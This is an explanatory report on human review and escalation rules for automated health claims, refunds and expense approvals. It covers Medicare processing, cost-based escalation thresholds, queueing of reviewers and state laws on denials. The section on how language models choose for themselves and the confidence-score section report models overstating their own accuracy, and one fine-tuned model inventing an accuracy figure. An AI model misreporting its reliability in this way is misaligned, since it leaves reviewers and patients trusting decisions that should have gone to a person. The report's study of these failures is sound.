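# Human review and escalation rules for automated claims, refunds and expense approvals

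## How is a claim, refund or expense decided automatically?

Software now does part of the work of deciding whether a health insurer pays a hospital's bill, a shop refunds a customer, or a company reimburses an employee's hotel stay. In health insurance, it is called automatic adjudication when software decides a claim from start to finish with no person involved. An exception is a case that the software cannot or may not finish. An escalation rule is the condition that sends a case to a person, and a review point is the place in the process where that person must or may examine it. The position of the review points determines which mistakes a person can still undo.

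### One health claim, step by step

Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, is a well-documented example. In fiscal year 2023, 16 private contractors processed more than 1.1 billion of its claims and paid out about $431.5 billion, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

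Suppose a clinic performs the same procedure on both of a patient's knees on one day and bills for each knee separately. The claim arrives electronically as a set of codes for the patient, the clinic, the date, the diagnosis and the services. The contractor's software confirms that the patient is enrolled, then runs "front-end edits". An edit is an automated check, and these early ones test whether the claim is complete and its basic details are valid.

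The software next checks for an authorization number, if the service needs one, and for duplicates. It rejects or denies exact duplicates automatically and sends suspected duplicates to more complex edits, to a person, or to both. The two knees could be mistaken for duplicates because the patient, clinic, date and procedure all match. A two-letter modifier on each line distinguishes them, RT for the right side and LT for the left. If the billing clerk forgets the modifiers, the lines look identical, and the software may block payment for work the clinic did.

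The software then checks coding and coverage. MedPAC counts over 4.5 million coding edits, which the government updates every quarter. Some stop a clinic from billing for part of a service on top of the whole, such as a heart rhythm strip alongside the full electrocardiogram that contains it. Others stop bills for improbable quantities, such as trimming 13 toenails. Coverage edits compare the diagnosis on the claim with the conditions for which Medicare pays for that service. The software thus uses codes, without the patient's chart, to assess medical necessity, which is whether a patient's condition justifies the treatment under the terms of the plan.

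If the claim is "clean", meaning it has no errors and needs no further investigation, the contractor must pay within 30 days or owe interest. Otherwise the software denies the claim, returns it for correction or places it in an exception queue. A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage is an adverse determination. Some payers also downcode claims, which means they pay at a lower-paying billing code than the one submitted.

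### Refunds and expense reports

A refund request has no standard codes. The customer explains the problem in a chat or a form, and the shop's system looks up the order and checks that the item is within the return period and hasn't already been refunded. The system may wait for the parcel to come back before it instructs the payment processor to return the money. Often only the customer knows whether an item really arrived broken, and the money can be sent within minutes of the request.

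An employee filing an expense report uploads a receipt and picks a category. Software reads the merchant, date and amount, matches them to a card transaction, compares the amount with the company's limits and checks whether the same receipt was submitted earlier. A manager or the software approves the expense, and the finance department reimburses the employee. If the employee paid with a company card, the merchant already has the money, so the decision determines only whether the company or the employee bears the cost.

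### Rules, scores and agents

Medicare's edits are fixed rules, so the same claim always gets the same result, and an auditor can read the rule that produced it. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that such decision trees are not new in health administration. A faulty rule fails in every case that matches it, so the damage is widespread but traceable.

A model trained on past cases produces a predictive score, which estimates how likely something is, such as a claim containing an error. Someone has to choose the threshold at which the score affects how a case is handled. Japan's claims agency combines scores with rules, according to healthnet.jp's *審査を巡る情勢について* (2025). Its model predicts how likely reviewers are to cut a claim or send it back. Claims that score high or are flagged by a rule go to a person, and the computer finishes the rest. The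 weak point of any such model is its training data. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. They greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, who often have less access to care, so less is spent on them.

Language models can process free text, which rules and scores handle badly. A model may only extract facts from a file. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract items such as injury severity and litigation risk from synthetic medical notes, phone calls and adjusters' reports. Clinicians rated its accuracy at 4 out of 5 or better in every category. The researchers acknowledge that their safeguards cannot fully prevent coherent but wrong answers, and real files may be messier than synthetic ones.

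A model can also recommend a decision. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on a company's past warranty claims, which are fairly similar to refund requests. To speed up the human adjuster's decision, the model proposed a corrective action based on the customer's complaint and its cause. In about 80% of the evaluated cases, the proposal was nearly identical to what the company had done. This figure measures agreement with past practice, which is not quite the same as correctness.

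An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. It chooses its own next step, whereas with a rule or a score a programmer has set the steps to payment in advance. A hard limit on what the agent may pay therefore has to be built into the payment system, not just written in the model's instructions. One process may use all three methods, with an agent reading the customer's message, a score estimating the risk of fraud and a fixed rule capping the amount.

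### Prior authorization and claims review

A health insurer may review the same treatment more than once. In prior authorization, the insurer decides before treatment whether to cover it. Claims review usually comes after treatment and determines whether to pay and how much. KFF also lists concurrent review, which takes place while the patient is receiving care, for example during a hospital stay. A refusal before treatment may mean the patient never receives it, whereas a refusal afterward starts a dispute about the bill.

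Traditional Medicare requires prior authorization only for selected items and services. In fiscal year 2024, it reviewed 175,577 requests for equipment such as powered wheelchairs and braces and refused 27.1% of them, according to *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025) by CMS, the federal agency that runs the program. It also reviewed 423,830 requests for certain hospital outpatient procedures and refused 20.8%. Private insurers use prior authorization more, but their own figures suggest that most claims don't require it. In testimony to Congress in January 2026, the head of Elevance Health said it applies to about 3% of the company's claims, and the head of CVS Health said his company approves 77% of requests "in near real time", according to RISE's *CEOs outline potential cost-cutting solutions to the rising cost of health care*.

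The use of AI is spreading to this earlier decision. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) describes insurers that have long used AI on bills and now use it for pre-approval and to recommend care. In 2026, Medicare began a trial in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services. MedPAC notes that these companies will earn rewards for reducing unnecessary spending, which gives them a reason to refuse requests.

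### Where a person can stand

A person who examines a case before the decision can prevent a wrong payment or a wrong refusal. Medicare uses this kind of review when it sends suspected duplicate claims to manual review. The review delays the decision, and in prior authorization the patient goes untreated while waiting.

A person can also step in after the software approves a case but before the money is sent, unless the refund is instant. Oracle, which sells claims software, lists the ability to hold payments among insurers' requirements. A hold stops a bad payment before it goes out, so the payer doesn't have to recover the money later. It doesn't help with a refused claim, because there is no payment to hold, unless the payer also holds back its denial letters.

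Later still, a reviewer can check a sample of finished cases. This is too late to prevent errors in those cases, though the payer can recover money or reopen a refusal. The larger benefit is finding repeated faults, so the payer can correct the rule and recheck the other cases it affected. Samples can be small. CMS reports that when Medicare's contractors review a provider whose billing looks unusual, they generally take 20 to 40 claims per round, for up to three rounds, and explain the errors to the provider after each round.

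A reviewer whose sample contains only payments will never find a wrongful refusal. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, regularly measures payment errors, but this measurement does not address improper denials of eligibility. CMS therefore requires states to devote part of a separate review to those denials.

The last place is the appeal. Medicare's contractors hear the first level of appeals themselves, and people with private coverage can eventually take a denied claim to a reviewer independent of the plan. An appeal can reverse a refusal and get the bill paid, but it can't make up for the months a patient went without treatment. Appeals rarely uncover wrong approvals, because people who were paid too much have no reason to complain.

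### Two kinds of error

A wrong approval costs the payer money. The payer knows where the money went and can try to get it back, although a shop that pursued a customer over a $30 refund (an invented figure) would probably spend more than it recovered. Medicare measures its improper payments every year, and CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) puts them at 6.55% of payments, or $28.8 billion. That total includes underpayments, though, and MedPAC attributes most of the errors to insufficient documentation, so many of those patients may well have needed exactly what Medicare paid for.

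A wrong denial leaves the patient without the treatment or with the bill, and it usually stands unless the patient, the doctor or a regulator contests it. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without individually reviewing medical necessity. The settlement set up a fund to compensate the people affected. Many denials probably go uncontested. HealthAxis, a software seller, reports in its article *Maximizing Claims Processing Efficiency with AI* that 65% of denied claims are never resubmitted.

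The number of wrong denials is harder to establish. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, fully or partly denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), but that total includes both justified and mistaken denials. Healthcare Dive observed after the January 2026 hearings that industry-wide figures are sparse and that insurers often dispute them. A wrong approval appears in the payer's accounts as a loss and a wrong denial as a saving, so the payer has much more reason to look for wrong approvals. Any rule for sending cases to a person therefore has to give each kind of error its own weight.

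### How much runs without a person

The most quoted adoption figure, that 84% of US health insurers use AI or machine learning, comes from *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Sixteen states surveyed 93 mostly large insurers, with answers due in January 2025, and 78 said they used it. Use has probably grown since.

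The figure is a poor measure of automatic adjudication because the survey left out ordinary fixed rules. It deliberately included fairly simple statistical models, as Humphreys (2025) explains on behalf of the regulators in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. But an insurer whose fixed rules deny thousands of duplicate claims a day without human review could truthfully have answered that it used no AI.

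In the survey's detailed answers, 31 companies across all markets already used AI in deciding claims. Of the 76 that sold individual policies, 52 (68%) were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and only 9 (12%) to deny them. Twenty-nine were already using it for approvals and 4 for denials. These counts are rough, since elsewhere in the survey only 18 companies reported having AI in production for any kind of prior authorization. Still, companies clearly prefer to automate approvals and leave denials to people.

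When NAIC asked companies what share of their algorithms ran with no human intervention, 54 of 84 said none and another 21 said 5%. These are shares of algorithms, not of claims, and a single algorithm may decide a million claims.

The available figures for the share of claims that software processes without human involvement come mainly from companies that sell the software. HealthAxis says that about 80% need no manual work, and HealthEdge's *How Improving Auto-Adjudication Rates Can Enhance Health Plan Performance* says that 15 to 20% still do. Independent figures are hard to find. The usual definition of the rate, given in OpsDog's *Claims Auto-Adjudication Rate*, includes automatic denials, so an insurer could raise its rate by denying more claims without review.

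Medicare processed more than a billion claims in 2012, and its contractors carried out about 1.4 million reviews for which they might ask a provider for medical records. That is well under 1% of claims, as AAPC's *Medicare Reviews Less Than 1% of Claims* reported from a study by Congress's audit office. The count may leave out simpler manual checks, such as a clerk comparing two suspected duplicates on a screen, but nobody compared the codes with the patient's chart for the great majority of claims.

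## Which cases should go to a person?

A review is worth doing only if it prevents more loss than it costs in wages and delay. Software should therefore escalate a case when the probability that its decision is wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong decision, exceeds the cost of a review. Otherwise it should act on its own decision. All three inputs are hard to measure, and the answer also changes when other cases are already waiting for review.

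### The break-even point

Let p be the probability that the software's decision is right, c_w the cost of a wrong decision that takes effect, and c_l the labor cost of a review. If the software acts, the average cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it escalates to a reviewer who always decides correctly, the cost is c_l. Escalation is therefore cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to:

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

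DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost as long as p is accurate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970 on models that may decline to answer when a mistake is too likely. Chow's rule, as described in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), expresses the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error. If that fraction is 0.2, the model answers only when the probability of being right is above 80%. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the software only has to establish which side of the threshold a case falls on.

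Suppose a reviewer costs the company $35 an hour and finishes 70 cases in an eight-hour day, so each review costs $4. The threshold for letting the software decide alone is then 80% if an error costs $20, 92% if it costs $50 and 99% if it costs $400. Software that is right 95% of the time should handle the $50 case alone and send the $400 case to a reviewer.

The cost of an error is usually the hardest number to estimate. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, estimated it for content moderation, where software decides whether posts and videos break the rules. They priced an error as the revenue a company loses when customers leave over it, and a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by hourly pay. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so the formula puts the threshold at 36%. When they tried a range of thresholds on held-out data, however, the cheapest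 was near 50%. Such a gap can arise when scores aren't exact probabilities, so it makes sense to check a calculated threshold against real cases.

An insurer that priced errors this way would leave out the harm to a wrongly refused patient, and the formula would send too few denials to a person unless the insurer added that harm. One remedy is to set separate thresholds for approvals and denials. If a wrong approval costs $50, a wrong denial $400 and a review $4, the confidence threshold is 92% for approvals and 99% for denials. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also proposes a threshold for each class of answer, but for the more technical reason that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the probabilities contain errors.

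### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Reviewers miss errors too. Let r be the share of the software's errors that a reviewer catches. Escalation now costs c_l plus the errors that slip through, (1 − r) × (1 − p) × c_w, and the threshold becomes:

1 − c_l/(r × c_w)

If reviewers catch only half the errors, the threshold falls from 92% to 84% for the $50 error, from 80% to 60% for the $20 error, and from 99% to 98% for the $400 error. An error that costs less than $8 is never worth a $4 review, even when the software is certain to be wrong. A company with worse reviewers should therefore send them fewer cases, and it will lose more to uncaught errors. Training reviewers or giving them more time per case may save more than any change to the threshold.

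This version assumes that a reviewer never turns a right decision into a wrong one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) instead assumes that when a small language model hands its task to a larger one, the larger model is right with a fixed probability q, whatever the small model would have answered. The final threshold is then q − c_l/c_w. If a claims reviewer who decides afresh is right 95% of the time, the threshold for a $400 error is 94%, because above that level the reviewer improves on the software's accuracy little or not at all. Which formula fits depends on whether the reviewer checks the software's decision or starts again.

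Reviewers are also better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to pass a case to a reviewer, taking into account the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own. The paper gives the example of a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma that a model diagnoses badly and a doctor diagnoses even worse. Escalating such a case would add cost and lower accuracy.

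Dividing cases well between people and an algorithm can substantially reduce errors. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied eye photographs used to check for retinal damage from diabetes. Doctors misjudged about 5.5% of the images and an algorithm about 4%. When the algorithm took some of the images and doctors spent their time on the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so the doctors' time on those was wasted.

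Raghu and colleagues rank cases by how much a person would improve the result, which may differ from how unsure the software is. Suppose the software is 70% sure of a $30 refund and 97% sure of a $2,000 bill, and an error would cost the full amount. The expected loss is $9 on the refund and $60 on the bill, so if a reviewer can check only one, it should be the bill.

### How language models choose for themselves

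Every time an agent calls a payment tool, it has in effect decided not to escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this decision. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two sizes of Qwen3.5, two of Meta's Llama models and two models from Mistral.

The tasks came from records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people had labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two movies a viewer would rate higher. A fifth dataset, used as a secondary check, contained moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The models tested on it escalated at least 68% of those cases.

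In each trial, the model made a prediction, saw it again and chose either to implement it or to escalate. Most prompts included a "signal", a sentence on how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that type of case. It might state that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different accuracies to estimate what they call each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

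These thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%, far above that of the larger GPT-5-mini, but in the Qwen pair the larger model had the higher threshold, 81% against 56%. A shop that replaced the model inside its refund agent could therefore greatly increase or reduce its reviewers' workload without changing any rules.

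The researchers then removed the signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Averages hid some of the errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but for individual case types they ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on Wikipedia comments.

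If an error costs four times as much as a review, a case should go to a person when the model's chance of being right is below 75%. Two models made the cheaper choice most often when the prompt stated the cost ratio and they could reason for longer. Qwen3.5-9B made it in 62% of cases by default, 64% with the cost ratio, 62% with longer reasoning, and 79% with both. GPT-5-mini rose from 65% to 76% with the cost ratio alone, and to 87% with more reasoning as well.

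Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. It then chose correctly almost every time, even on the movie task, which they had left out of its training. But without the signal, the model made up an accuracy figure, typically 75 to 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48 to 68% of the time.

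A claims department rarely has such a signal, and estimating that number is most of the difficulty. The study also tested only yes-or-no predictions, not claims, refunds or expenses. Its models were small or are now old, so its thresholds are a poor guide to current frontier models. But a model's threshold probably still can't be guessed in advance, so a company has to measure it, and measure it again each time the model changes.

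### Why a confidence score is not enough

A score is calibrated if cases scored at 90% turn out right 90% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in either direction raises costs. If scores run 10 points too high, a threshold of 92% lets through cases that are right only 82% of the time. If an error costs $50, each of those cases costs $9 on average, while a review costs $4.

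Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. It rated almost every answer at 90 or above, so a confidence threshold can do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found two models better calibrated than its human tester on multiple-choice questions. It also found that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. Calibration is worse for agents that must estimate their chances before starting a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models making such estimates for command-line tasks overestimated their success by 13 to 41 percentage points, and a small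 model was the furthest off.

A badly calibrated score can still put cases in a useful order. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates were far too high, but in about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved problem had the higher score. A company can correct the scale from its own records. If people have checked 500 cases with a score of 95% and found 410 of them right, the actual accuracy for such cases is about 82%.

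The share of cases that software can handle depends heavily on how the confidence score is produced. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compared several methods against a target of 95% accuracy. Software could handle 62% of the answers with a component trained specifically to estimate confidence, but only 0.5% with a language model acting as judge. With one version of the model's own stated confidence, no threshold reached the target. The 95% is an average over all the answers the software handled. The cutoff was a score of 0.53, and answers just above it were probably much less reliable than the average. The cost formula applies to each of these borderline answers individually, so a company that checks only the average will automate too much.

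Past human decisions can also be used to estimate confidence. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) simulated the review of patients' treatment histories, estimating confidence from how consistently physicians had decided similar cases. Reducing the remaining error to 5% took 28% less review than when cases were chosen by the model's self-reported confidence, and 46% less than when they were chosen at random.

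Even a calibrated score has gaps. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where similar examples went both ways, from novel ones, which differ from anything in the training data. Ambiguous cases tend to get lower scores, but novel ones may not. A new billing code or a forged receipt can produce a confident mistake, so the system needs a separate check for unfamiliar cases. The score also doesn't account for the stakes, so a $30 refund and a $30,000 hospital bill can both score 97%.

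### The order of the checks

A system should apply its escalation rules in a fixed order, so that a high score can never override a limit. It should first check for mandatory stops, which are cases that a person must decide whatever the score, because the law requires it, the evidence is missing or contradictory, or the software has never handled that kind of case.

Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, describe an underwriting agent that assesses whether to insure a business and at what price. A person must authorize every decision. The agent can only read data, and its output form has no field that could trigger a binding action. In 500 test cases, the agent working alone would have wrongly accepted 18 risky customers. Adding a second model to criticize the first one's reasoning reduced this to 5, which the human underwriter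 would still need to catch.

High-value and hard-to-reverse cases should also go to a person. The value limit comes from the same formula as the threshold. Suppose a company's records show that its highest-scoring cases are right 98% of the time, and it has too few of them to show a higher accuracy. A $4 review then pays for itself whenever an error costs more than $200, because 2% of $200 is $4. Above $200 a person should decide, however high the score. The limit also has to apply to running totals, or a customer could split one large request into several small ones. At any given amount, an error costs more if it is hard to reverse. A shop can cancel store credit but may never recover an instant transfer, and a wrong refusal of urgent treatment may be impossible to put right.

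The score then sorts the remaining cases, using a threshold that should be based on costs. Lieberthal and colleagues' claims prototype filters out poor extractions with an adjustable default threshold of 0.7. If an insurer used the same threshold to release payments and each review cost $4, it would be the right threshold only if an error cost about $13.

Finally, a random sample of the cases that passed every check should go to a person. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that when a system accepts its own answer, nobody learns whether the answer was right. If early results at one confidence level happen to be good, that level can look safer than it is. The system then stops sending those cases to people and never collects the evidence that would expose the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the worst about any confidence level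 on which it has few human verdicts. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) mentions another approach, reserving part of the reviewers' capacity for labeling cases. The right sample size depends mainly on how rare the errors are.

For example, suppose a $150 refund has a calibrated score of 97%, and an error would cost the full amount. The refund triggers no mandatory stop and is under the $200 limit, but its score is below the 97.3% threshold for a $150 error, so it goes to a person. With a score of 98%, the software would pay it unless it was selected for the random sample.

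### Choosing the reviewer and the deadline

The reason for an escalation should determine who receives it. Bachar and colleagues had their models mark whether a case was inconclusive because it lacked evidence or because the policy didn't cover it. They propose sending hard judgments to senior reviewers and using policy gaps to prompt changes in the guidelines. In an expense system, an experienced reviewer can decide whether a blurred receipt is good enough. Whoever owns the travel policy should decide whether the company pays for hotel gyms, and that decision also settles later claims for them.

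*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is about software development, but its requirements for an escalation apply equally well to payments. Each escalation should state who owns the decision, what is at stake, the evidence, the options, a recommended action and why the software can't decide. It should also record what is on hold and what event will restart it. When a quick, shallow approval is both likely and harmful, the guide recommends getting the reviewer's own judgment before revealing the agent's recommendation. The reviewer also needs options other than approval, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists four permitted actions: confirm, correct, abstain or escalate further.

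Every escalation needs a deadline well before the payer's own deadline, such as the 30 days Medicare's contractors have to pay a clean claim. The company also has to decide in advance what happens if no reviewer responds. For a small refund that a shop can afford to lose, paying at the deadline is usually cheapest. A large or irreversible payment should stay on hold and pass to a named deputy, then to a manager. A missed deadline should never result in a denial, because the payer would then save money by understaffing its review team. An indefinite hold can have the same effect as a denial, as it does for a patient awaiting prior authorization.

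### How many reviewers?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an escalation percentage doesn't define an operating policy without the expected number of human cases. Suppose a company decides 10,000 cases a day and escalates 12% of them. At 70 reviews per person per day, those 1,200 cases require at least 18 people. Reviewing a 1% random sample of the other 8,800 cases adds 88 reviews and requires a nineteenth person.

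Eighteen reviewers are enough only if nothing varies. If one is ill, the other 17 complete 1,190 cases a day and the backlog grows. If a new rule pushes the escalation rate to 15%, 1,500 cases arrive each day but the full team can review only 1,260, so 1,200 are waiting after five days.

Waits are long even on ordinary days when a team has almost no slack. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory in which the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. Their model treats the whole team as a single server, so it gives only a rough guide to this example:

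| Reviewers | Reviews possible per day | Share of capacity in use (ρ) | ρ/(1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,260 | 95% | 20 |
| 19 | 1,330 | 90% | 9.2 |
| 20 | 1,400 | 86% | 6 |
| 22 | 1,540 | 78% | 3.5 |

Two extra reviewers cut the average wait by more than two-thirds. The wait grows when some cases take far longer than others. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI reduces the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few errors escape review and later take a long time to repair. Tasks then wait longer than they did without AI, unless the team working without AI was already busy more than about 76% of the time.

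A company can also have enough reviewers in total but too few specialists. Bartolucci and Vivo define capacity by the scarcest group of reviewers, not the overall headcount. If 120 of the 1,200 cases need a physician, and a physician can review 30 a day, the company needs four physicians and 16 other reviewers. A team of 18 with only two physicians would fall behind on the cases that need the most expertise.

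### When the queue is full

A long queue makes each review more expensive, because every new case delays the others. Saketos and colleagues add the cost of this delay to the cost of the review, which lowers the confidence required for the software to decide a case without review as the backlog grows. If a $4 review also causes $6 worth of delay, the confidence required when an error would cost $50 drops from 92% to 80%. Once the queue is full, their system can't escalate cases, and the software's answer stands however doubtful it is. In their test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account was essential to keeping costs low when the reviewers couldn't keep up.

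Reviewers under pressure make a similar adjustment. In the model of Bartolucci and Vivo, a reviewer who wants to minimize total cost checks fewer cases as the queue grows and spends less time on each. In one example, risky drafts become more common, and the error risk at which a reviewer checks a case rises from about 11% to 33%. With less time per case, reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors. Bartolucci and Vivo note that busy periods are often also the risky ones. A faulty rule, for instance, can fill the queue with its own mistakes, and reviewers would then check less carefully just as errors become more common.

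One safeguard is to set the limits before there is pressure to relax them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* caps the share of cases sent for review based on the available staff, then looks for a threshold that also keeps errors within a set limit. The company chooses the threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another. Nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. If no threshold meets both limits, the system isn't fit to run alone.

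Another approach is to control what enters the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) caps reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week, and adjusts what it admits to fit that limit. It relies on Little's law, under which the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it, so the wait can grow indefinitely if the backlog has no limit.

For a payer, this means deciding before a surge which cases can lose their place in the review queue. Small, reversible approvals can go through on a lower threshold during the surge, and reviewers can check a larger random sample of them afterward. Mandatory stops and proposed denials should stay in the queue. If those alone exceed the reviewers' capacity, the payer can add reviewers, slow the automation that produces the denials, or pay the doubtful claims and recover the money later.

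## When does the law require a person to decide a health claim?

In a growing number of US states, and in parts of the federal system, software may approve treatment on its own, but a qualified person must make or review any denial based on medical necessity. An automated system must therefore stop and refer every such denial to a person. Insurers can generally set their own threshold for automatic approvals.

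According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland already had such laws. The statutes differ on who must review a denial and what that person must do, although summaries make them sound nearly identical.

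### What counts as review

Five of the laws treat denials on medical necessity as follows:

| State and bill | Who decides or reviews | What that person must do | Decisions covered | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Before, during and after treatment | January 2025 |
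| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Review each denial individually, with independent medical judgment | Prior authorization and claims | July 2026 |
| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional | Consider the same three things as in California | Prior authorization | June 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | A physician in the same or a similar specialty, if a physician made the request | Sign a statement of the specific reasons | Prior authorization | AI limit July 2026, reviewer rule January 2027 |
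| Utah SB 319 | A person who knows the condition or consults a specialist who does | Not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Prior authorization | January 2027 |

California's limit on software is the strictest of the five. Its statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), bars software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. One sentence, read literally, also covers approvals, because it reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional. But the provision on who may refuse a request mentions only denials and modifications.

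Texas bans using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). The state still allows software to do administrative work and look for fraud.

Washington and Iowa prohibit AI only from being the "sole" means or basis of a denial. Suppose software recommends refusing a knee operation and a reviewer clicks "agree" ten seconds later. If the law required nothing else, the insurer could argue that a person took part in the decision. The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) makes that argument harder because it also requires a licensed professional to evaluate the specific clinical issues in the request.

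Iowa relies more on the reviewer's expertise. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) allows AI to do the first review of a request. From January 2027, a physician who refuses another physician's request must be trained to treat the condition. The insurer's review organization must attest to those qualifications in writing and, if the requesting physician asks, arrange a consultation within seven business days. A different reviewer must hear any appeal.

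The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) bars a medical director from relying solely on a recommendation from any other source when reviewing a denial. The law does not mention AI, but this rule covers software as well as nurses and outside companies. The original bill banned the use of AI to deny care. The legislature dropped that ban, and the enacted version lets the director see an AI recommendation before deciding. It does not specify whether deputies may do the reviews. A director who personally reviewed a hypothetical 1,000 denials in a 40-hour week would have an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

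Utah's credential requirements for reviewers are the least strict. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) refers to the person who makes a denial only as "an individual" and requires a license only for reviewing appeals. That individual must either exercise independent medical judgment or have consulted a specialist. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), however, describes the law as requiring healthcare professionals to make denials.

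None of the five laws sets a minimum time for a review or requires the reviewer to form a view before seeing the software's recommendation. A physician who handles 70 denials in an eight-hour day has just under seven minutes for each. An insurer could probably comply with most of these laws at that pace if its files showed that the physician had considered the right documents.

Several of the laws set deadlines, so an insurer can't leave escalated cases in a queue indefinitely. California generally allows five business days once the insurer has the information it needs, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. Washington allows three calendar days for a standard electronic request and one if the request is urgent. A Californian denial notice to a doctor must also give the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number, and a Washington notice must list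 the credentials and specialty of whoever oversaw the decision.

### Denials that need no clinician

Most of these laws apply only to decisions about medical necessity. KFF notes that they don't necessarily cover administrative denials, such as when the plan excludes that type of care. Software can usually also reject a claim on its own if the claim fails a routine check, such as the duplicate check that could block payment for the two knee procedures.

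The line between a medical denial and an administrative one isn't always clear. For example, a doctor might request a spinal injection but leave out the notes on earlier physical therapy. A clinician must be involved if the insurer refuses the injection as medically unnecessary, but software may be able to refuse the request alone if the reason is missing information. The patient goes without the injection either way, so an insurer under pressure to save reviewers' time has a reason to call the denial administrative. Utah requires insurers to report how many requests they deny for incomplete information, which could help its regulator notice if insurers start to favor that reason.

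Arizona's original bill also covered refusals based on a treatment's "experimental status" or on any other reason involving medical judgment, but the enacted law covers only those based on medical necessity. Iowa may have the broadest rule. Its limit on AI concerns medical necessity, but its 2027 rule on qualified reviewers applies, as written, to any denial of prior authorization.

### Downcoding

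Downcoding often falls outside these rules too, because the insurer still pays something. It may accept that an office visit was necessary but dispute how complex it was.

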